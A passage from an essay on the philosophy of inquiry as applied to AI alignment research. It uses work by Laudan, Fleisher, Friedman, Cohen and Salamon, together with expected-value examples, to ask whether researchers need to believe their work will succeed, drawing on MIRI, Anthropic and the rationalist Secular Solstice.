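Anthropic shares some of MIRI's doubts but still invests in alignment research, including work on training data and automated researchers. In June 2026, it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, partly so alignment research can keep up. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic also warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might be closer than many people believe.

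MIRI wants a halt, whereas Anthropic asked for the option of one. But both think alignment research has better prospects if it has more time. MIRI doubts that the research can succeed unless policy first gives the field more time. The two organizations therefore disagree mainly about how much research can achieve without a long delay.

Anthropic and MIRI also benefit differently from partial success. A method that makes current models more reliable improves Anthropic's products even if it fails on much stronger systems. MIRI sells no models, so the same result is worth less to it. This difference gives Anthropic a legitimate reason to fund research that MIRI would not, and also a commercial motive to believe the research is promising.

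### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

One proposed solution to the researcher's dilemma is that she should choose what to work on using norms of inquiry, the standards for which questions and hypotheses to pursue. These norms need not require her to believe that her work will succeed.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory, in his sense, is to treat it as if it were true, and he thought scientists should accept the one that has solved the most important problems so far. To pursue a theory is to work on it, and Laudan thought it rational to pursue whichever approach is making the fastest progress, even if an older rival has solved more. In the early nineteenth century, for example, John Dalton's atomic theory had fewer successes than the established chemistry of affinities between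 substances. Chemists could still reasonably pursue it because it was quickly explaining the fixed proportions in which elements combine.

Laudan's test helps show where Leike and MIRI disagree about alignment. Leike can cite rapidly improving audit scores as a reason to pursue current methods. MIRI could accept that the scores have improved but deny that this is progress on the core problem, which concerns systems whose work people cannot check. Neither side has to show that current methods will probably succeed.

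Scientists also often argue for their theories with great conviction. Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement* (2018), thinks inquiry benefits from such committed advocates but doubts that belief explains their commitment. When equally capable colleagues disagree, a scientist who firmly believes her own theory is probably overconfident. Fleisher therefore proposes another attitude, endorsement, which *How to Endorse Conciliationism* distinguishes from outright belief and degrees of confidence. A scientist who endorses a theory defends it, reasons from it in her research and plans experiments around it. Her reasons can include the theory's promise and the benefit to the field of having someone work on it.

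The benefit to the field can be large even when each approach is unlikely to work. Suppose ten research teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of solving a problem. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If all ten rely on the same wrong assumption, they may all fail. A member of any one team can endorse its approach while giving it a credence of only 0.05.

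One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* on LessWrong made a similar argument against the change of strategy. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a supposed medium for light, before Einstein's new ideas about space and time made it unnecessary. The reader wanted more people to try unusual approaches, since such progress can look impossible until shortly before it happens. This is a good reason to pursue neglected approaches, but weaker evidence that one of them will work, because a field can also be stuck on a problem that is too hard for it.

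Some philosophers worry that endorsing a theory one does not believe is insincere. Fleisher's *A Defense of Endorsement* replies that it need not be, because it deceives no one. That is plausible among researchers who understand that their colleagues are arguing for a favorite theory. An executive deciding whether to release a model may not understand this, so a researcher who tells him that her safety method works should say whether she believes it.

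### A 5 percent chance of a large result

Laudan compares approaches within a science, but MIRI had to compare research with politics, and no common rate of progress applies to both. Expected value does. Suppose one project has a 5 percent chance of a result worth 100, and another has a 90 percent chance of a result worth 3. If failure is worth nothing in either case, their expected values are

0.05 × 100 = 5 and 0.90 × 3 = 2.7.

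The first project is the better choice, although anyone who takes it on should expect to fail. It remains better as long as its chance of success is above 2.7 percent, so a person who cares about expected value doesn't need to persuade herself that the chance is 60 percent.

This calculation needs an honest estimate of how valuable success would be, because people can make almost any project look worthwhile by attaching a tiny probability to an enormous benefit, such as preventing human extinction. But both of MIRI's plans were meant to prevent the same catastrophe, so it had to judge which plan its work would help more, not how large the benefit would be.

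### Ranking small probabilities

MIRI gave no probabilities for its two plans, but invented ones show how much an inflated estimate could matter. Suppose an organization's work would have a 1 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe if it pursued alignment research and a 3 percent chance if it pursued policy. If prevention is worth 100, research has an expected value of 1 and policy has an expected value of 3. If staff keep up their morale by believing that research has a 5 percent chance, they will value it at 5 and stay with it, losing two-thirds of the value they could have expected from policy.

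When every option is unlikely to work, a mistake of a few percentage points can reverse their ranking, even though this mistake is small by the usual measure of accuracy, expected squared error. Raising a credence from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 0.04², or 0.0016, to that error, a hundredth of what the researcher adds by going from 0.2 to 0.6.

Optimism about both options would do less damage. If the staff also multiplied the chance of a political solution by five, they would value research at 5 and policy at 15, and still choose policy. But the belief that alignment is tractable favors research alone. By MIRI's own account, until shortly before the change it considered an international agreement so difficult that it had much more hope for alignment research. If staff had protected that hope to keep themselves working, they might have stayed with research that, on their evidence, was no longer the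 best use of their time.

MIRI's judgment about the field as a whole did not settle what MIRI should do, because a plan's chance of working is also different from how much one organization can raise that chance. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, published her dissent in a note to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and wanted it to remain a substantial focus, with more of it supporting regulation and safety standards. Suppose MIRI's research would raise the 1 percent chance by a tenth, to 1.1 percent, while its campaigning would raise the 3 percent chance by only a hundredth, to 3.03 percent. Research would then add more than three times as much, even though the political plan is more likely to work.

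MIRI may also have been too pessimistic. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied on LessWrong that nobody could be so certain this far in advance about how difficult alignment is. He put the chance that alignment failure would destroy most of the future's value at about 50 percent, which he considered more than enough to justify a pause. Either estimate can therefore justify a pause, but the best division of effort between research and politics depends much more on which one is right. If Dai is right, MIRI may have moved too many people away from useful research.

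In the same discussion, a member of MIRI's staff said that real and major progress on alignment would be a reason to have less confidence in a shutdown. That answer makes sense only if MIRI's strategy depends on its credences, and it commits MIRI to looking for evidence that would change them.

### Friedman on counting windows

Norms of inquiry can also conflict with norms of belief. Jane Friedman argues in "Inquiry and Belief" (2019) that people should not inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. On her view, a researcher who believes outright that her method removes deception should stop testing whether it does. Brown's surgeon, who knows which kidney to remove but checks the notes anyway, looks like a counterexample. Friedman could reply that the surgeon has reopened the question, or is following a procedure without really inquiring. Either way, a researcher who accepts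 Friedman's norm has a reason to avoid becoming certain too early. The norm matters less to a researcher whose credence is 0.6, because she still regards the question as open.

Friedman, in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), describes a broader conflict between epistemic norms and zetetic norms, which govern inquiry. She imagines standing outside the Chrysler Building in New York, counting its windows because she wants to know how many it has. As she counts, she has excellent evidence about many other things, such as what the people around her are wearing. According to a standard epistemic norm, she may form any belief for which she has excellent evidence, but if she stops to form all these beliefs, she will lose count.

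She therefore violates what Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, describes as a basic principle of inquiry: a person ought to do what is necessary to resolve her inquiry. Under this principle, she may not form some beliefs that the epistemic norm permits. Friedman suggests that philosophers respond to this conflict by treating all epistemic norms as norms of inquiry.

An alignment researcher could be in a similar position. Her evidence may permit her to re-estimate the odds of success every morning, but this would take time from her experiment and perhaps discourage her. Good inquiry might require her to leave the question alone until the experiment is finished. Like the woman counting windows, she would not have to believe anything false. She would, however, have to return to the question before making a decision that depends on the answer, such as whether to start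 another project.

Friedman's conflict therefore justifies some deliberate inattention. It would justify more if the principle about necessary means had no limits. If a researcher could complete an important inquiry only by raising her credence from 0.2 to 0.6, the principle would require her to raise it. If the norms of inquiry were also the only epistemic norms, the inflated credence would seem epistemically right, and she would be making the same trade as the atheist scientist who believes in God to win a grant. Friedman could avoid this result by including a rule against believing beyond the evidence among the norms of inquiry. But that rule would limit which means a person may use, and the researcher could not appeal to her inquiry to override it.

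### Thorstad's separation of the two

David Thorstad gives a simpler answer in *Inquiry and the epistemic* (2021). He argues that traditional epistemic norms concern which beliefs are justified, while norms of inquiry concern how to conduct an investigation. Ethics similarly distinguishes between judging a person's character and judging her actions, and a good trait sometimes leads someone to do the wrong thing. Epistemic norms and norms of inquiry can also conflict, which can be uncomfortable but doesn't show that either set needs revision. On this view, the woman outside the Chrysler Building would be justified in believing many things that she would be unwise to think about while counting.

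In another paper, Thorstad argues that people have no epistemic duties to open or close an inquiry, to gather evidence, or to choose important questions over trivial ones. They may still have practical duties to do these things, such as the duty to inspect a ship full of emigrants. In *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, Falbo (2023) likewise thinks norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical.

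Some readers will object that a scientist who never tests her favorite theory has an intellectual fault as well as a practical one. Thorstad has to explain that reaction away, perhaps by saying that her research is bad for the purposes of science. But his separation is useful for the alignment case, because it allows all the benefits of an investigation to be reasons to undertake it without being reasons to believe anything about how it will turn out. MIRI could judge that research had poor prospects and still fund some, and a developer with the same low estimate could make research its main safety effort.

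### The researcher who needs to expect success

For a researcher motivated by expected value, this removes the dilemma. She can have a credence of 0.2 that the field will succeed, or 0.05 that her own project will, and still work as hard as the project deserves. An inflated credence would not make her work harder and could lead her to choose badly.

The dilemma remains for someone whose effort depends on expecting to succeed. Suppose a researcher works at only 40 percent of her capacity on a project she thinks will probably fail, and its chance of success is proportional to her effort. The project with a 5 percent chance of a result worth 100 then has only a 2 percent chance, and its expected value is 2. If she works at full capacity on the likelier project, she should choose that one, because its expected value is 2.7. Her temperament affects which project is best for her, much as it would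 affect whether she should work alone or in a team.

She still loses something by being honest. If she could make herself believe that the long shot would probably succeed, she would work on it at full capacity and its expected value would be 5, which is 2.3 more than her best honest option. She can use norms of inquiry to choose the better of her honest options, but following them won't give her the motivation she lacks. How much she loses depends on how discouraged she gets. The long shot is the better honest choice for anyone who keeps more than 54 percent of her effort at low odds. The researcher in the original example kept 80 percent at a credence of 0.2, and if she kept as much here, the long shot would be worth 4 to her without any false belief.

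An experiment can succeed even if the method it tests fails, which may help with the remaining loss. A study might have a 95 percent chance of showing clearly whether a training method removes deception, but only a 5 percent chance of showing that it does. A researcher who needs to expect success can honestly expect to answer the question. But she will be as discouraged as before unless she wants the answer for its own sake or sees how a clear failure would help her colleagues.

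Endorsement may help too. Fleisher suggests that it can be more resilient than belief, and a commitment that never depended on thinking a theory likely to be true could survive evidence against it. But he is defending the commitment as rational, and whether it keeps a discouraged person working is an empirical question.

Critics of MIRI's update worried that people would give up on alignment research. One LessWrong reader, who wanted more unusual approaches, feared a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" that would stop people from trying. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, predicted that the organization would have little political influence but would succeed in discouraging technical research. Neither offered evidence that this was happening. If people did leave the research, some may have responded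 sensibly to low odds by choosing more useful work, while others may have lost heart even though research was still the best thing they could do.

MIRI's new strategy would not have suited people discouraged by low odds either, since MIRI thought its political work would probably fail too. It has still continued that work since 2023 and planned to hire more people for it. This shows that a group can sustain an effort for years without expecting to succeed. It is weaker evidence of how common that ability is, because people who need better odds were unlikely to join MIRI or to stay.

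## “I believe that we will win”: acting on a claim without believing it

People who share MIRI's outlook do not always talk as if they expect to lose. On 6 December 2025, nearly 500 people attended the Bay Area Secular Solstice in a Berkeley theater. Rationalists (members of an internet-born movement devoted to better reasoning) hold this evening of songs and speeches every winter. Royster's *At Bay Area’s Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* describes how Raymond Arnold, who created the holiday in 2011, told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He feared that advanced AI would soon wipe out humanity, and he thought this might be the last Solstice. The songs that followed were more defiant.

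Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was there and agreed with Arnold about the odds. In *Little Echo* (2025), he wrote that humanity loses by default and that he acts accordingly. Yet the essay begins and ends with "I believe that we will win." He explained that this echoed an advertisement for the US men's team at the 2014 World Cup, and added that the team did not win.

If "I believe that we will win" is a prediction, it contradicts the rest of the essay, because someone who thinks the odds are against humanity gives it less than a 50% chance of surviving. On LessWrong, one reader responded by quoting Yudkowsky: "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." Yudkowsky adds that anyone who needs a good thing to happen should use a plan for that. *Beliefs Are For True Things* defends the same rule against believing something because it is useful, sounds nice or would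 be welcome. Another reader claimed only to have hope, meaning that victory is possible and worth working to make more likely.

The maxim counts against Mowshowitz only if his sentence expresses a belief. He described going back to his computer almost every day to work on the problem, so he was not using the sentence as a substitute for a plan.

### Taking a claim as a premise

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) describes how a person can rely on a claim without believing it. It defines belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true when one considers it. Acceptance is a policy of using the claim as a premise in deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. People can choose to adopt such a policy even though they cannot choose their feelings at will. A defense lawyer, for example, can accept for the purposes of the trial that her client is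 innocent while believing that he is guilty.

Michael Bratman's "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" emphasizes that people accept claims for some purposes and not others. In one of his examples, a man thinks his chair and his ladder are equally likely to be in good condition. When he sits down, he takes for granted that the chair is sound, but he doesn't do the same with the ladder before climbing it, because a fall from it would be much worse. He is equally confident in both claims but accepts only the one about the chair, for a practical reason.

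Practical reasons like these are therefore the right kind of reason for acceptance, even if they are the wrong kind for belief. If the billionaire offered a million dollars for reasoning from the premise that Napoleon is alive, an evidentialist could do so and earn the money.

The alignment researcher with a credence of 0.2 can likewise plan her experiments on the premise that the field will succeed. But if she also uses that premise to choose between her two projects, she will pick the wrong one, just as she would if her credence were 0.6. She should use her credence to choose the project, and adopt the premise only for the work that follows.

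Acceptance is a poor description of Mowshowitz's sentence, however. He acts on the premise that humanity loses by default. If he accepted that humanity will win, he could conclude that nobody needed his work and spend every day as he planned to spend that one, with friends and watching football. He also describes the hopeful sentence as an echo in his head that "doesn't care" about the odds. That sounds more like the involuntary feeling that Cohen uses to define belief than like a policy.

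### Bets and kickstarters

Anna Salamon's *Believing In* (2024) proposes a different attitude, believing in something, that fits the sentence better. At a test session for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". At the time she thought they did not understand what beliefs were, but she later decided that believing in something is a separate and useful attitude.

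Salamon compares an ordinary belief to a bet on an outcome that the belief does not affect, and believing in something to backing a Kickstarter campaign, where a project goes ahead only if enough people pledge money. Someone who believes in her bakery is investing in it and expects further investment to have good results. She can be deeply committed without being very surprised if it fails. It makes sense for her to believe in good projects rather than bad ones, even though the goodness of an outcome is no evidence that it will happen. It often helps to believe in things publicly. For example, people who want to turn a party into a dance party need to know who else would dance.

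On this reading, Mowshowitz is pledging his effort to human survival and inviting others to do the same. He wrote "believe that" rather than "believe in", but Salamon points out that people often leave out the "in" when they mean this attitude.

One LessWrong reader's comment on his essay shows how such pledges can matter. Some friends are thinking of starting a band, and consider it worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 50 percent. They put the chance at 70 percent if everyone stays committed and near zero if anyone leaves. Suppose there are four of them, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of staying. The band's chance of success is then

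0.7 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.46,

so they should not start. If public commitments raise each member's chance of staying to 95 percent, the band's chance rises to about 57 percent, and they should. Nobody has to believe anything beyond the evidence, because the commitments are themselves evidence that the others will stay. James's train passengers needed a signal of this kind before they could safely stand up to the robbers.

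The reader suggested that band members might get the same result by each saying "I'm certain we'll succeed". Exaggerating puts the speaker's reputation at stake, which makes leaving harder. But 57 percent is far from certain, and the reader worried that outsiders might invest money because of the exaggeration. A promise to stay for a year would bind the members without misleading anyone about their chances.

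A reviewer of *Believing In* doubted that Salamon had found a separate attitude, and was inclined to reduce it to an ordinary belief that investing in a project will have good results, plus a public commitment to the project. The attitude would be no less useful to the alignment researcher if this were right. She can think her work is worth doing, and commit to it in front of her colleagues, even if her credence that the field will succeed is 0.2.

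The reviewer's other, more serious criticism concerns Salamon's example of aiming to finish a difficult email in three hours while predicting that it will take longer. The target assumes that the printer works and nobody calls, and it helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence. The reviewer thought that telling oneself "I'll get this done in three hours" might be "semi-self-aware self-deception". It is if the target replaces her prediction, as it would if she promised the email in three hours. She can avoid this by giving the longer figure to the person waiting for the email.

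### Whether the words would work in the open

Salamon distinguishes this attitude from deception by asking whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see the process that produced it. Suppose a chief executive tells her staff, "We are going to make this model safe by spring." If she says it because she has found a plausible approach and committed the budget, staff who learn this may still want to join in. But if she puts the chance at 10 percent and says it because she fears they would leave if they knew, the statement will stop working when they find out.

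*Little Echo* passes this test easily. Mowshowitz stated the grim odds alongside the hopeful sentence and admitted that the team in the advertisement had lost. Readers of his newsletter could see all this and still thanked him, one of them for the "pep talk".

The band members' claims of certainty only partly pass the test. The claims may still work within the band, because each member knows that the others are staking their reputations rather than making a forecast. But an investor who learned that the claims weren't forecasts would want his money back. Anyone applying the test therefore has to specify the listeners, because a statement that passes with colleagues may fail with the public.

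The test can also miss some kinds of influence. Dim lights, a 28-person choir and hundreds of voices singing the same words can move people who know how the effect works. Someone could leave such an event more confident that humanity will win, or that it will lose, without having heard any argument. The performance would pass the test, since it would have its intended effect even if she knew how it worked, but it would still have changed her credence for no good reason. Writing down an estimate beforehand would help her notice the change, as it would with Soares's cultivated beliefs.

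### Motivation without the belief

Acceptance or a public pledge may not motivate someone who is discouraged by low odds. A lawyer can argue from the premise that her client is innocent without caring whether he goes to prison, and the researcher could reason from the premise that alignment will succeed and still feel that her work is hopeless. Soares's swimmer does have the drive, but it comes from her feeling of conviction rather than from a premise about who will win.

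Salamon had to train herself to try her hardest while knowing she would probably fail, and she spent about 20 hours practicing on difficult games. She thinks it was hard at first partly because missing a target felt shameful, as though she had made a false prediction. This is one person's report about games, where losing has no lasting consequences. She asked readers for their own experiences and was especially curious whether the method works in teams.

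Readers also discussed the problem under *Future Proofing Solstice*, Arnold's announcement of the 2025 event. One doubted that anyone could believe the world was ending and stay healthy, any more than a person can have a healthy car accident. Another replied that people in encircled armies and besieged cities have often had to keep working when most of them expected to die, and that some ways of facing this were better than others. This reader admitted knowing about sieges only from books. Soldiers in a siege also have orders and an immediate task, which researchers often lack when their experiments may take years.

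The Solstice affected people differently. Arnold told Royster that, according to the feedback, a small minority felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while many others found the event moving or even "healing". In a comment on *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), Arnold's account of the evening, one attendee wrote that the hopeful ending seemed weakly argued after the darkness before it. The previous year's Solstice had left this attendee defiant and ready to work, but this one left them "angry and sad". Nobody seems to have checked whether the people who responded well worked any harder afterward.

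### From acting as if to believing

Acting on a claim can also lead a person to believe it. Pascal advised unbelievers to act as if they believed for this reason, and a researcher who reasons all day from the premise that alignment will succeed is doing much the same thing. Unlike Pascal's unbelievers, she means to drop the premise when she turns to other questions, such as whether a model is safe to release. But she may forget to, especially if her colleagues have adopted the same premise and nobody mentions the odds anymore.

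In Bratman's example, the man would bet on the ladder at the same odds as on the chair, so his bets show his credence even though his behavior varies. The researcher can likewise check her own credence by asking herself now and then what odds she would accept on the field's success. If the probability implied by her answer has risen from 0.2 to 0.35 and she cannot name evidence for the change, the premise has probably influenced her belief.

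Another reviewer of *Believing In* described a friend who completes large projects partly because he has "delusion on his side". The people who work with him generally know the work will be hard. A team like this can benefit from both his energy and their realism, provided the realists make the decisions that depend on a forecast.

### What newcomers hear

Regulars at such an event can hear "we will win" the way football fans hear a chant, but a newcomer may not know whether the crowd is making a pledge or a prediction. According to Royster, the 2025 guest list included AI researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several nonprofits, so a newcomer might reasonably treat the words as expert testimony.

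A pessimistic message can mislead in the same way. Heninger (2024), in *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, complained about the Berkeley event of December 2023, which he attended as a Christian who worked at an AI safety office. He thought the speakers had increased concern about extinction by treating it as common knowledge instead of arguing for it, which felt to him like a "Dark Art of Persuasion". He recalled that one speaker implied there was a proof that alignment would fail and hoped the proof had a subtle flaw. Heninger guessed that the median person in the room put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 25 percent, which is worrying but much less bleak than the speaker implied.

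His complaint is about how people come to hold a view, so it would apply even if the view were correct. Most people judge what is reasonable to believe partly by what those around them seem to believe. If everyone in a room has private doubts but hears the others singing, they may all overestimate how much the others agree.

Arnold was aware of this danger. He expected fewer than a quarter of the 2025 audience to share his pessimism. He held three rehearsals, tried to invite people who would dislike the theme, and was still revising a speech shortly before the event. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice*, he wrote that he had wanted to help people face a fear, not change their beliefs, and that organizers should not use a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to persuade people. But he sincerely believed what he told the audience, and a newcomer who assumed that the audience shared his views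 would have thought it far more pessimistic than Arnold expected it to be. An organizer can reduce this problem by saying how widely opinions in the room differ, before hopeful and grim songs alike.

The same confusion could do more harm inside an AI company. If a new employee hears "we will solve alignment" at every meeting, she may mistake the slogan for her colleagues' considered estimate. She may then repeat it to someone deciding whether to approve a release.

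### How convenient assumptions compound

In an April 2022 essay, Yudkowsky described a further danger of planning from unlikely premises. He thought humanity had almost no chance of solving alignment, and he imagined a reader with a clever scheme for saving the world. The reader grants that the scheme will probably fail, but proposes to act as if it will work because otherwise everyone will die. This is acceptance for a practical reason, and Yudkowsky rejected it.

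One of his objections was that people who reason this way seldom stop at one assumption. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they say they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. He thought that if there were ever a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once, but in practice people do not count how often they have used it.

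Suppose a research plan works only if AI progress slows down, current training methods carry over to much stronger systems, and rival developers adopt the result. If each of these has a probability of 0.3 and they are independent, the probability of all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

Each assumption may seem tolerable when the planner adopts it, because she has already taken the earlier ones for granted. By the third, she is planning for a world that has less than a 3 percent chance of being real. If success is worth 100, her plan has an expected value of at most 2.7, although it seems worth 100 to her once she has accepted all three assumptions. An alternative that needs none of these assumptions and has a 5 percent chance of the same result is worth 5.

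The assumptions may not be independent. Slower progress might raise the probability of the second to 0.6, and the first two together might raise the probability of the third to 0.8. If so, the probability of all three is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.144. The planner can reasonably use that figure if she has evidence for the connections. However closely the assumptions are connected, the probability that all three hold can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, which is 0.3 here.

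Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* offers a more hopeful way to think about long odds. In card games, an out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. Good players who are behind know they will probably lose, but they keep looking for outs until the game is over. If 4 of the 44 unseen cards would save a player, she has about a 9 percent chance of drawing one next. She should still play as if one of those cards is coming, because if it isn't, she will lose whatever she does. Ladish concedes that this way of thinking could encourage people to rely on "comfortable improbabilities".

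The card player's reasoning is sound because her choice makes no difference if the card does not come. Yudkowsky's imagined reader is usually not in the same position, though he claims to be. The money and people his scheme uses could go to other plans, some of which might work even if his assumption is false. Yudkowsky also expected that the people ready to use any unforeseen opportunity would be those who had kept working on the situation as it really was.

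The researcher with a credence of 0.2 is even less like the card player, because one of her two projects is valuable only if the field fails. Before adding another assumption to a plan, she can list the ones it already relies on, with her credence in each, and work out the chance that they all hold.
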